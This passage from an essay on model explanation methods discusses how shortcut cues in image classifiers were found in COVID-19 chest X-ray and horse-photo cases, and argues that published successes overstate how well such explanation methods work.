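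The researchers found these cues without explaining any diagnostic model. They trained networks to detect a single shortcut, such as sharpness, and tested whether those networks could separate the positive images from the negative ones. The networks could do so on COVIDx, but not on three collections that medical professionals had curated. The method can only test for shortcuts that someone already suspects. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* likewise recommends checking the images before training, and warns that adding data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts.

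Software that finds concepts automatically might help developers discover faults they don't already suspect. Adebayo and colleagues examined ACE, which clusters image segments into concepts. Its segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25 per cent of the images they tried, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Why published cases look better than the method

Researchers publish the searches that find a fault, so the published cases give no success rate. A developer who looks through 200 maps, sees nothing wrong and releases the model has no case to report, even if the model later fails. The published cases probably also over-represent faults that are easy to see, because a bright patch on a copyright tag makes a more convincing picture than a slight difference in contrast.

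In the debugging case studies and the horse case, the people looking for faults had also built one of the tools being demonstrated. They knew how to read its output, and they chose which findings to describe. Adebayo and colleagues add that many reported successes involved signals the researchers already knew about or suspected. This is partly true of the COVID-19 study, because earlier work had found that networks could use text on X-rays to detect pneumonia.

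None of the case reports compares the explanation with a search that takes less effort. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the horse tags would probably have remained undiscovered without methods such as LRP, because they had gone unnoticed for so long. But they cite no one who had looked for such tags and failed. A person looking through a hundred horse pictures would see about twenty with a tag, and might well become suspicious. The padding fault is a better example of what a search by eye can miss, and it is on record only because the same team then tried a second method.
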